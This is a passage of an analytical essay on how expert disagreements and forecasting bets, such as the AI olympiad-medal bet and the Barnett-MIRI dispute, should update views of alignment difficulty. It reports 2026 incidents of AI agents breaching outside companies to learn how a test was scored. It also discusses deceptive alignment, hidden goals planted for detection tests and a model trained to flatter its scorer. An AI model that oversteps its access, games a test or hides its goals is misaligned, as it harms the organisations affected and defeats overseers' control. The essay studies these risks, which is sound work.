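Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach. He thought a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone who broke new ground, and that most people with cleaner records had never made any big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted to correct for this and still take his ideas seriously. His example was a donor deciding whether to fund an organisation whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky gives the claims a 90% chance of being right and Ngo gives them 10%. If the donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure the other 70%, the result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. That makes the organisation about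 twice as valuable as it would be on Ngo's figure alone, which Ngo considered a small difference compared with the donor's other uncertainties.

Rohin Shah thought the difference could be thousands of times larger. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity saves the future in only one case in 10,000. On Shah's own estimate of less than 50%, it does so in more than half of cases. The participants were arguing about how much to trust Yudkowsky's estimate, but Shah had only heard the 99.99% figure second-hand. Another participant guessed that the real figure was about 95%, which would change one case in 10,000 to one in 20.

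### Barnett's argument about human values

The second dispute was about a theory. In October 2023, a few months after conceding his own bet on AI progress, Barnett asked whether GPT-4 had shown MIRI to be wrong about one part of alignment. His argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* has four steps:

1. MIRI described two separate tasks. Someone has to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people can, and someone has to make an AI care about maximising that function.
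2. MIRI's researchers said the first task would be hard, mainly because human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 can nearly do the first task. It usually gives reasonable answers to moral questions, so developers could soon use a model like it as the function.
4. The first task is therefore easier than MIRI suggested, and its researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they used to.

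Barnett argued that GPT-4 would actually tell people which outcomes were good. This is different from understanding human values, because an AI can understand them and still lie about them or say nothing. Barnett stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that an AI would fail to understand human values. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

Many readers missed the distinction between an AI understanding human values and acting on them. In the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right values into the AI's preferences. In his view, human values are complex and therefore a small target, which developers are likely to miss even if the AI can describe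 it perfectly. Soares likewise said he had never argued that AI would struggle to understand values. He cited the abstract of his old paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs at MIRI, explained why an AI might understand human values without caring about them. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, so training tends to correct those beliefs. But suppose its developers want it to value diamonds and it wants to calculate digits of pi instead. If it believes that producing diamonds will help it calculate more digits, it will produce diamonds throughout training, and training won't correct its goal. A critic answered that developers choose what to reward, so they can correct bad behaviour as thoroughly as false beliefs. This is probably the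 most important disagreement in the exchange, and GPT-4's answers to moral questions do little to settle it, because an AI with either goal would give the same answers.

Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and didn't share them. In *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might be faking its ethics, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of these models do. He calls this significant evidence, though not proof, that smarter AI will be easy to align. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they would still care when they were much more powerful. He said he would change his mind if there were a model that people could not trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its input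 and output.

### What the older texts support

The older texts clearly support MIRI on one point, that it did not expect a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. Its 2017 technical agenda said that building a system smart enough to work out the intended goals is not enough, because developers must also make the system pursue them. The agenda compared such a system to people, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

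But Barnett had said this himself, and several texts support his narrower claim that MIRI saw a second difficulty. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first problem was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He then said most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's decisions to the result, which are the two tasks in Barnett's first step.

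In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man wants a genie to rescue his mother from a burning building but asks only for her to be further from its centre, so the genie could satisfy the wish by throwing her out. Barnett took the essay to mean that a safe wish must contain all the judgements the man would make. Yudkowsky said he meant that a complicated wish is hard to get into an AI's preferences. The story suits both readings because a genie that does exactly what the words say lacks a full description of the wish and doesn't care what the man intended. One reviewer complained that a note Yudkowsky later added to the essay narrowed its meaning.

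Barnett's strongest quotation comes from a page that he assumed Yudkowsky had written on Arbital, a website for explaining ideas about alignment. The page describes a hypothetical function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and says such a function would probably solve "the whole problem". As of 2017, no proposal for finding one had survived criticism. GPT-4 is not that function, because the function would have to capture human values "in all [their] glory", and GPT-4 answers moral questions about as well as an ordinary person does.

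Soares relied on this difference. He said the hard part of specifying values was finding ideas that would still be good after a very powerful AI had pushed them as far as possible, and that even ordinary people cannot do this directly. Barnett replied that MIRI had never asked for perfection, since Yudkowsky had said he would settle for an AI that didn't kill everyone. But he accepted that an AI could find bugs in a human-level description of values if it optimised that description to the extreme. Both therefore thought GPT-4's moral judgement would not be enough for a superintelligence, though they disagreed about how much it would help.

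MIRI was wrong about the order in which AI abilities would arrive. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people at science in general, and said that this changed some of their models of AI. Barnett suspected that they had thought specifying values would be hard because they expected language ability to arrive just before AGI, too late to help with alignment. He quoted a remark Yudkowsky had endorsed in 2010, that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. In context, though, the remark was about how soon one ability would follow the other, not about alignment.

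### How much GPT-4 should have changed MIRI's view

I think the texts support Barnett's claim that MIRI had presented specifying values as a real difficulty, and also MIRI's reply that it had never been the main one. GPT-4's common sense about morality should therefore make alignment look at least slightly easier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed with much of Barnett's argument but agreed on this point. He reasoned that if GPT-4 had lacked that common sense, people would have taken it as evidence that alignment was harder, so the opposite result must be some evidence that it is easier.

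Nobody in the discussion could say exactly how much evidence GPT-4 provided, because nobody produced a probability from before the event. Suppose that in 2015 a pessimist had given a 60% chance that an AI still worse than people at science would answer moral questions sensibly, and an optimist had given 90%. GPT-4 would then favour the optimist by 1.5 to 1, or about 0.6 bits. If the pessimist had also said 90%, it would favour neither. One of MIRI's defenders recalled telling people at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that moral questions would be no harder for language models than any others. The prediction was correct, but it came after GPT-3 and can't show what MIRI expected in 2007 or 2017.

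Bensinger asked for a specific way in which good language models would make a superintelligence easier to control. Someone suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary English that people could read. Bensinger said MIRI had been interested in that kind of research too, but didn't think it solved a major part of the problem. Barnett gave a probability of more than 50% that his general approach would work to his own satisfaction. Under this approach, developers would train an AI using a language model's judgements of good and bad outcomes, but they would also have to make sure that the AI really adopted the goal. Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, said this last requirement sounded like basically the whole alignment problem.

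Yudkowsky thought recent progress had made the outlook for alignment worse overall. The success of deep learning made him much more pessimistic, because nobody can easily see how such systems work. The central role of language models made him slightly less so.

Barnett offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, but MIRI's researchers didn't doubt it. When he asked Soares what language models would still be unable to do by about 2028, Soares proposed training one only on material from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares didn't expect upcoming models to reinvent the indirect answers that alignment researchers have proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He gave no probability, and he thought the experiment would only tangentially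 test the relevant ability.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported similar breaches by Anthropic's models.

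These incidents bear on a 2023 forecast by Barnett, who wrote that he didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. An agent that breaks into a company to find out how a test is scored looks a lot like Mickey's broom, because it pursues the goal it was given and ignores limits that any sensible person would assume. But Barnett gave no probability, deadline, or rule for deciding which tasks are similar. He could reply that an agent in a hacking test is already trying to break into computers, and that choosing the wrong target is a more ordinary mistake than flooding a room.

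MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring also fits the incidents, if the same models would have said when asked that breaking into Hugging Face was wrong. But the incidents are not strong evidence for pessimists over moderates. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately turn against people, and a moderate can accept that current systems misbehave while expecting developers to fix them before it is too late. The breaches are stronger evidence against the view that models that answer moral questions well will reliably behave well when they act on their own.

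The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had estimated the odds that METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and escape deactivation. Breaking into another company's computers might be a step towards this, but doesn't meet the study's condition by itself.

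## How far a settled bet should move a view of alignment difficulty

An AI winning an olympiad gold medal can indirectly change someone's estimate of the risk from AI, though it doesn't measure how hard alignment is. Someone who learns of the medal may expect a faster takeoff, which would leave less time to get alignment right. She may also trust Yudkowsky more and move towards his opinion of alignment. How far she should move depends mostly on assumptions that the medal doesn't test.

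### From the medal to takeoff speed

In 2022, Christiano announced shifts from 30% to 50% for a hard takeoff and from 25% to 40% for transformative AI by 2040. These imply likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 2. He didn't say how either shift would change his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

To work that out, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 50% in a hard takeoff and 15% in a gradual one. Both figures are invented. If a hard takeoff has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 15%, or 25.5%. If it has a 50% chance, the overall probability is 32.5%.

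This increase of 7 percentage points is the 20-point shift in the probability of a hard takeoff multiplied by the 35-point gap between 50% and 15%. People who see a smaller gap should change their estimates less. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% with a hard takeoff and 80% with a gradual one would go from 83% to 85% overall, because she expects a catastrophe at almost any takeoff speed. A sceptic who puts those chances at 2% and 0.2% would go from 0.74% to 1.1%.

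The date of transformative AI matters too, since an early arrival leaves less time for alignment research. Suppose (again inventing the numbers) that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and 20% otherwise. Christiano's shift from 25% to 40% on arrival by 2040 would raise the overall chance of catastrophe from 22.5% to 24%. But we can't just add this 1.5 points to the 7 points from takeoff speed, because the two increases overlap if early arrivals are also more likely to be sudden.

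The actual result justified less than the full shift, because no AI had solved the hardest problem. If Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff stopped at 45%, the estimated probability of catastrophe in the first example would be about 31%.

Part of the shift should also have come before the contest. Christiano's figures imply a 28.3% chance of a hard takeoff if no AI won gold. A week before OpenAI's announcement, Manifold's traders gave gold a 45% chance. An observer who agreed with them and used Christiano's figures would already have put the chance of a hard takeoff at 0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 28.3%, or about 38%. The announcement would have added only 12 points to that, and about 4 points to her estimate of catastrophe. In May, when the market price was 82%, her estimate of a hard takeoff would have been 46%. This calculation assumes that news about AI affected her view of takeoff only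 by changing the chance of a medal. That is too simple, but it shows why nobody should apply the whole 2022 update to a result that many people half expected.

### Does the 2025 result support a hard takeoff?

When Christiano said that gold would count against smooth scaling, he had in mind a win by a fairly traditional theorem prover. Such a win would have fitted his reasoning quite well, because it might have meant that a lab had jumped ahead by finally making a serious effort in a neglected field, and that the same could happen in others.

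The winning systems were language models from two companies in the most crowded part of AI. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), an OpenAI researcher credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and more computing power while the model works on a problem. He also said AI had progressed to solving problems that take top human contestants longer, from about 0.1 minutes per problem on a set of simple word problems to 1 minute on MATH, 10 on an American school competition and 100 at the olympiad.

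If that progression is a fair summary, AI improved very quickly but fairly regularly. That is closer to the smooth scaling that Christiano expected to see less of after a gold medal. OpenAI chose the four tests afterwards, so the regularity may be partly an illusion. But Epoch AI's finding that AI could already solve problems as hard as the five in question is also evidence against a sudden jump. One sceptical commenter on the announcement said he would have expected about the same performance from training bigger models harder, and was surprised that OpenAI claimed to have needed a breakthrough.

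There is a case for the opposite reading, because a jump in language models, unlike one in theorem proving, would have contradicted Christiano's belief that jumps become rare in crowded fields. If the new methods OpenAI said it had developed produced most of the gain, the medal counts against his belief more than he had planned for, but the company disclosed too little for outsiders to tell. Another commenter pointed out that many forecasts had not distinguished a formal theorem prover from a language model, and thought the two required different updates but didn't know what those updates should be.

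On balance, the medal seems to support a hard takeoff less than Christiano expected. If we guess that the likelihood ratio was 1.3 instead of 2.3, the probability of a hard takeoff rises from 30% to about 36%, and the probability of catastrophe in the first example rises from 25.5% to 27.5%.

The case for earlier powerful AI is better. The OpenAI researcher recalled that in 2021 his doctoral supervisor asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Like the tournament forecasters, he badly underestimated progress. It is less clear how far progress in mathematics carries over to the rest of the economy. The sceptical commenter argued that a computer can, in principle, check any proof by translating it into a formal language, so training might have built something like a proof checker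 inside the model. On his account, that would help the model at the olympiad but not with tasks such as running a company, where no such check exists.

### From the medal to trust in Yudkowsky

Someone who can't judge the arguments about alignment herself may rely on a weighted average of experts' estimates. Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% and a moderate puts it at 20%. These numbers are illustrative, though the lower one is close to Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover. With equal weights, the average is 55%. If the pessimist wins a bet and the observer doubles his relative weight, as Christiano first suggested, the average rises to about 67%. If she instead multiplies his weight by 1.05, as a reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* proposed, it rises to about 56%.

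The medal adds either twelve points or one, depending on the factor chosen. To justify doubling, the observer has to assume that whoever made the better olympiad forecast is also the better judge of alignment.

We can put a probability, c, on that assumption. If it holds, gold has a 16% chance when Yudkowsky is the better judge of alignment and an 8% chance when Christiano is. If it doesn't hold, the olympiad forecasts reveal nothing about who is the better judge, and the chance of gold is 12% in both cases. The factor by which Yudkowsky's relative weight should rise is then

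(0.12 + 0.04c) / (0.12 − 0.04c) = (3 + c) / (3 − c)

| Probability that the olympiad forecast reveals the better judge of alignment | Factor | Average estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 55% |
| 7% | 1.05 | 56% |
| 20% | 1.14 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 61% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

There are good reasons to choose a low value of c. Both men made the forecast quickly, and Christiano doubled his after looking at old exam papers, which has nothing to do with alignment. Neither man based his number on predicting that general language models would win. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, although few of its questions were about AI.

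The observer should also remember the bets the two men didn't make. Yudkowsky would probably have lost ground on at least one of them, on the growth of AI spending. If she adjusts her trust only for the question that happened to have numbers and a deadline, she misjudges how well each man foresaw the following years.

The bet should carry some weight, because people who forecast AI badly over four years have given some reason to doubt their longer forecasts. A factor between 1.05 and 1.15 seems defensible, and would raise the average from 55% to 56 or 57%. Many people would change their estimate more than that after reading one persuasive essay.

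### Counting the medal twice

An observer can use the medal to revise both her view of takeoff and her trust in the two men, but she has to keep the two effects separate. Suppose the moderate rethinks takeoff and raises his estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 27%. The observer doubles the pessimist's weight and gets two thirds of the pessimist's 90% plus one third of the moderate's 27%, or 69%. This is consistent if the moderate moved only because of what he learned about AI from the medal. If he moved partly because he had come to trust the pessimist more, the observer is counting the pessimist's correct forecast twice.

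Christiano's announced shift may include some of this. He listed a bit of credit for Yudkowsky separately from his change of mind about hard takeoff, but that change moved him towards Yudkowsky's position, and he never said how much of it came from respect for Yudkowsky's judgement. A reader who adopts Christiano's 50% and then also doubles the weight they give Yudkowsky's views is probably overreacting.

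Someone who shortened her timelines when GPT-4 came out, and again when language models started solving competition problems, has already accounted for much of the progress that led to the medal. She also shouldn't treat Barnett and Besiroglu's loss as independent confirmation.

### What a capability result leaves out

A critic might object that none of this is about alignment. The olympiad tested whether an AI could prove theorems, and an AI that proves them brilliantly might be easy or impossible to align. In the takeoff example, the medal changed the chance of a hard takeoff but not the 50% and 15% figures, which contain nearly everything that pessimists and moderates disagree about.

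The objection is mostly right, but a capability result can reveal what kind of system is becoming powerful, and some kinds may be easier to align than others. In the discussion below OpenAI's announcement, for example, readers noticed that the model's proofs were terse and often ungrammatical, and several thought they resembled the notes that language models write to themselves while reasoning. One commenter said developers have an economic reason to reward shorter reasoning, which could turn it into jargon that people can't read. This would be bad for alignment because, in the commenter's view, most reasonable hopes for aligning a general AI built from a language model depend on people being able to follow its reasoning.

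Another commenter was relieved that the proofs were no harder to read than published samples from similar models. But OpenAI had released only the final proofs, so nobody outside the company knew what the model's private reasoning looked like. The result was at most weak evidence about whether people will be able to supervise such systems.

Mathematical ability might also help researchers with alignment directly. A commenter suggested that language models might for a time be good at mathematics but still poor at acting on their own, and that people could use them during that time to speed up theoretical work on how agents behave. Someone else asked which theorem they should have the model prove, and how they would know it was the right one. This is a serious difficulty, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would not make any AI safer.

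### When evidence about alignment arrives

Pessimists can also argue that even experiments on the alignment of today's systems leave the main question open. People often make this point by saying that humanity must align AI correctly on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), ties the phrase to the first time, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Developers can study and fix failures that happen before that point, but a later failure may be fatal. The AI will also be in a situation that no earlier test could fully reproduce, because an attempt to take over would now succeed.

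Moderates can accept all of this and still think earlier evidence has some use. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes several of their arguments. Christiano distinguished the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try from the claim that they can't learn anything before it, and he expected ordinary trial and error to teach them a lot. The alignment researcher Sam Marks thought Yudkowsky's framing played down the value of tries that aren't critical. The post also includes the argument that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch them.

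Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which worked the first time because engineers had learned enough in less dangerous settings that resembled the real one. He thinks the central worry about AI is that there may be no sufficiently similar setting to practise in. The disagreement is therefore largely about how closely the safer settings resemble the dangerous one. In terms of likelihood ratios, good behaviour by weak systems is evidence that alignment will succeed only if it is more common in worlds where alignment succeeds than in worlds where it later fails.

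Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, provides unusually specific evidence for both sides. At the start of 2024 he had given probabilities that three possible sources of misalignment would be catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's probability in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text on a large enough scale produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% |
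| Further training accidentally brings out a misaligned character that the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% |
| Training on long tasks in the real world produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% |

By late 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%, because models had become much larger without this happening. If we use the midpoints, 7.5% and 3%, the change implies evidence of about 2.6 to 1 against this danger. The shift wasn't dramatic, since he had already argued in 2023 that the danger was small, but it is a clear case of current systems, and not the olympiad, changing an expert's mind about alignment.

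Hubinger was much less reassured about the rest. Models had developed misaligned characters, but people could easily detect them because the models wrote down their bad intentions or gave themselves away in made-up scenarios. Developers could also still check most of a model's work by reading it, so they hadn't yet had to supervise a system smarter than they were. He thinks current models are quite well aligned and that people have so far met only the easy versions of the problem.

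The danger he considered most serious had barely appeared. Companies have a strong incentive to train AI on long tasks such as running a business, which reward gaining money and influence. He argues that enough of this training would produce an agent with lasting goals of its own, and that most such agents would pretend to be aligned so that training didn't change those goals. The pretence would earn full reward, so training wouldn't push the goals back towards what the developers wanted. If he is right, a well-aligned system and a dangerous one would both behave well during training.

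The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came after he wrote this. Moderates expect people to learn from failures like these, since nobody died and investigators could work out what the agents were trying to do. But because the agents' aims could be worked out, the break-ins don't show whether people could detect a system that hid its aims well.

A pessimist can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that current models would behave well 95% of the time if alignment is going to succeed and 80% of the time if it is going to fail. Good behaviour then favours success by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, and bad behaviour favours failure by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. But she can't count bad behaviour as evidence of failure and give good behaviour no weight at all, because if good behaviour is equally likely in both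 cases, bad behaviour must be too.

### Anticipating a change of mind

Carlsmith criticised this mistake in an earlier essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In 2018 he had overheard a worried person say that experimental results could make them more worried, but that only theoretical arguments could reassure them. The person was speaking casually, but Carlsmith objected that evidence doesn't work that way. He made the same complaint about people who say their theory makes no confident predictions before the catastrophe, then claim credit for whatever seems to fit it. Christiano had made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky in 2021.

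Carlsmith's essay is mainly about people who become much more worried whenever a new AI comes out, even though they expected AI to improve. If they were consistent, their earlier estimates would already have included the worry they expected to feel later. In his example, someone gives GPT-6, then a distant future model, an 80% chance of being "scary smart". She would put the probability of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so her overall probability should already be 42%.

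But before she has seen the model, the danger may feel unreal, and she may guess that seeing a scary one would make her only 20% confident of doom, which puts her overall probability of doom at 18%. If she later sees the model and jumps to 50%, she has learned something about her earlier guess, because the model's abilities were what she had expected. She could also lose money. Expecting to be at 20%, she might agree that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. She might then find that she values the ticket at $50.

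Carlsmith admits to an error of this kind. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then, which implied that humanity had about a 92% chance of being fine if they did. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds suggested. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

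It's sometimes reasonable to expect to become more worried. In an example from the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Her risk of death is 8% now, and she expects an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when she sees no sign. A moderate who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position. Each capability result is more evidence that powerful AI will arrive, so it should make her slightly more worried. It shouldn't raise her estimate of the risk to 50%, because she has learned nothing about how dangerous that AI would be.

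The olympiad medal fits this description well. Christiano avoided the mistake by writing down beforehand how he would react, so he couldn't dismiss the medal or panic about it without contradicting himself. Carlsmith anticipated that some people would shrug if an AI won the olympiad, because it would happen in the ordinary world, where they still had back pain, and wouldn't feel like the frightening event they had imagined.

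The same rules apply to pessimists. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance that her estimate will ever fall to 99%. If she can easily imagine experiments that would make her that hopeful, her present estimate is too high. Carlsmith doesn't want people to keep an old estimate just to be consistent, though. If it was simply wrong, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and move to the right one.

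### What a bet on alignment itself would need

To test their views of alignment more directly, the two camps would need to bet on an observable result that both accept as relevant, assign it clearly different probabilities, and set a deadline early enough for the answer to be useful. Most candidate bets fail at least one of these conditions.

Alignment difficulty can be defined in ways that people can't observe. *Understanding how hard alignment is*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dividing the number of years humanity would take to build an aligned AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety by the number of years it will take to build AGI in the world as it is. Pessimists and moderates would surely disagree about this ratio, but only one of the two scenarios can happen, so a bet on it could never be settled directly.

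An actual market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is*, avoids this problem because it depends on what a company says. It resolves to an optimistic, intermediate or pessimistic scenario if Anthropic expresses roughly 80% confidence or more in that scenario before 2030. Anthropic doesn't have to use numbers or the scenarios' names, so the decision could be subjective, and the market's creator promised not to bet for that reason. The deadline is clear, but the market measures the opinion of a company that sells AI. A pessimist could expect Anthropic to announce that alignment is easy and still think alignment will fail.

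Recent essays contain estimates that people could try to bet on. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* (2026) calls the difficulty of alignment a major crux. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models, and guesses that 10 to 20% of the work of solving alignment is done. Nobody has defined what 1% of the work would be, so two people could disagree about this figure indefinitely. Hubinger's three probabilities are about more specific dangers, but he set no deadlines or rules for deciding whether the dangers had appeared.

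His essay suggests a better kind of test, in which researchers deliberately create a misaligned model and check whether their methods detect the problem they know is there. In one experiment he describes, he and his colleagues gave a model documents about an imaginary AI that flatters the system that scores it. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it picked up the others without further training.

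A bet could build on this. Suppose one team secretly trains hidden goals into ten models using long, realistic tasks, and a second team has a month to find them. Ana, a pessimist, gives a 25% chance that the second team will identify at least eight of the goals by the end of 2028. Ben, a moderate, gives 60%. Success would provide about 1.3 bits of evidence for Ben's view over Ana's, and failure would provide about 0.9 bits for Ana's over Ben's. With these invented numbers, either result would provide roughly as much evidence as the olympiad medal, and the evidence would be about alignment.

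| Possible bet | Would both sides accept the observable result? | Do their odds differ? | Does it settle in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio of years to aligned AGI and to AGI | No, because half of it never happens | Probably | No |
| What Anthropic says about alignment | Doubtful | Perhaps | Yes |
| Whether AI can judge moral questions as reliably as people | Yes | No, as Barnett found with MIRI | Yes |
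| Human survival until 2030 | Yes | Only if the pessimist expects an early end | Not if the pessimist is right |
| Whether a team can find hidden goals that others have planted | Possibly | Unknown | Yes |

Ana might still refuse. She could say that goals people plant are easier to find than goals that arise by themselves in a much smarter system, and that she also expects the team to succeed. If she gives the team a 55% chance, a success provides only about an eighth of a bit of evidence for Ben's view. The METR question from the 2023 study has a related weakness, because most participants expected to change their minds very little whatever METR found.

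Before the test, Ana and Ben would also have to say how each result would change their estimates of catastrophe. They could disagree about this, as participants in the 2023 study did about whether very fast economic growth would be a good or bad sign. Suppose Ana puts catastrophe at 90% and would lower this to 80% if the team found the hidden goals. If the team has a 25% chance of finding them, she has to commit to raising her estimate to about 93% if it fails.
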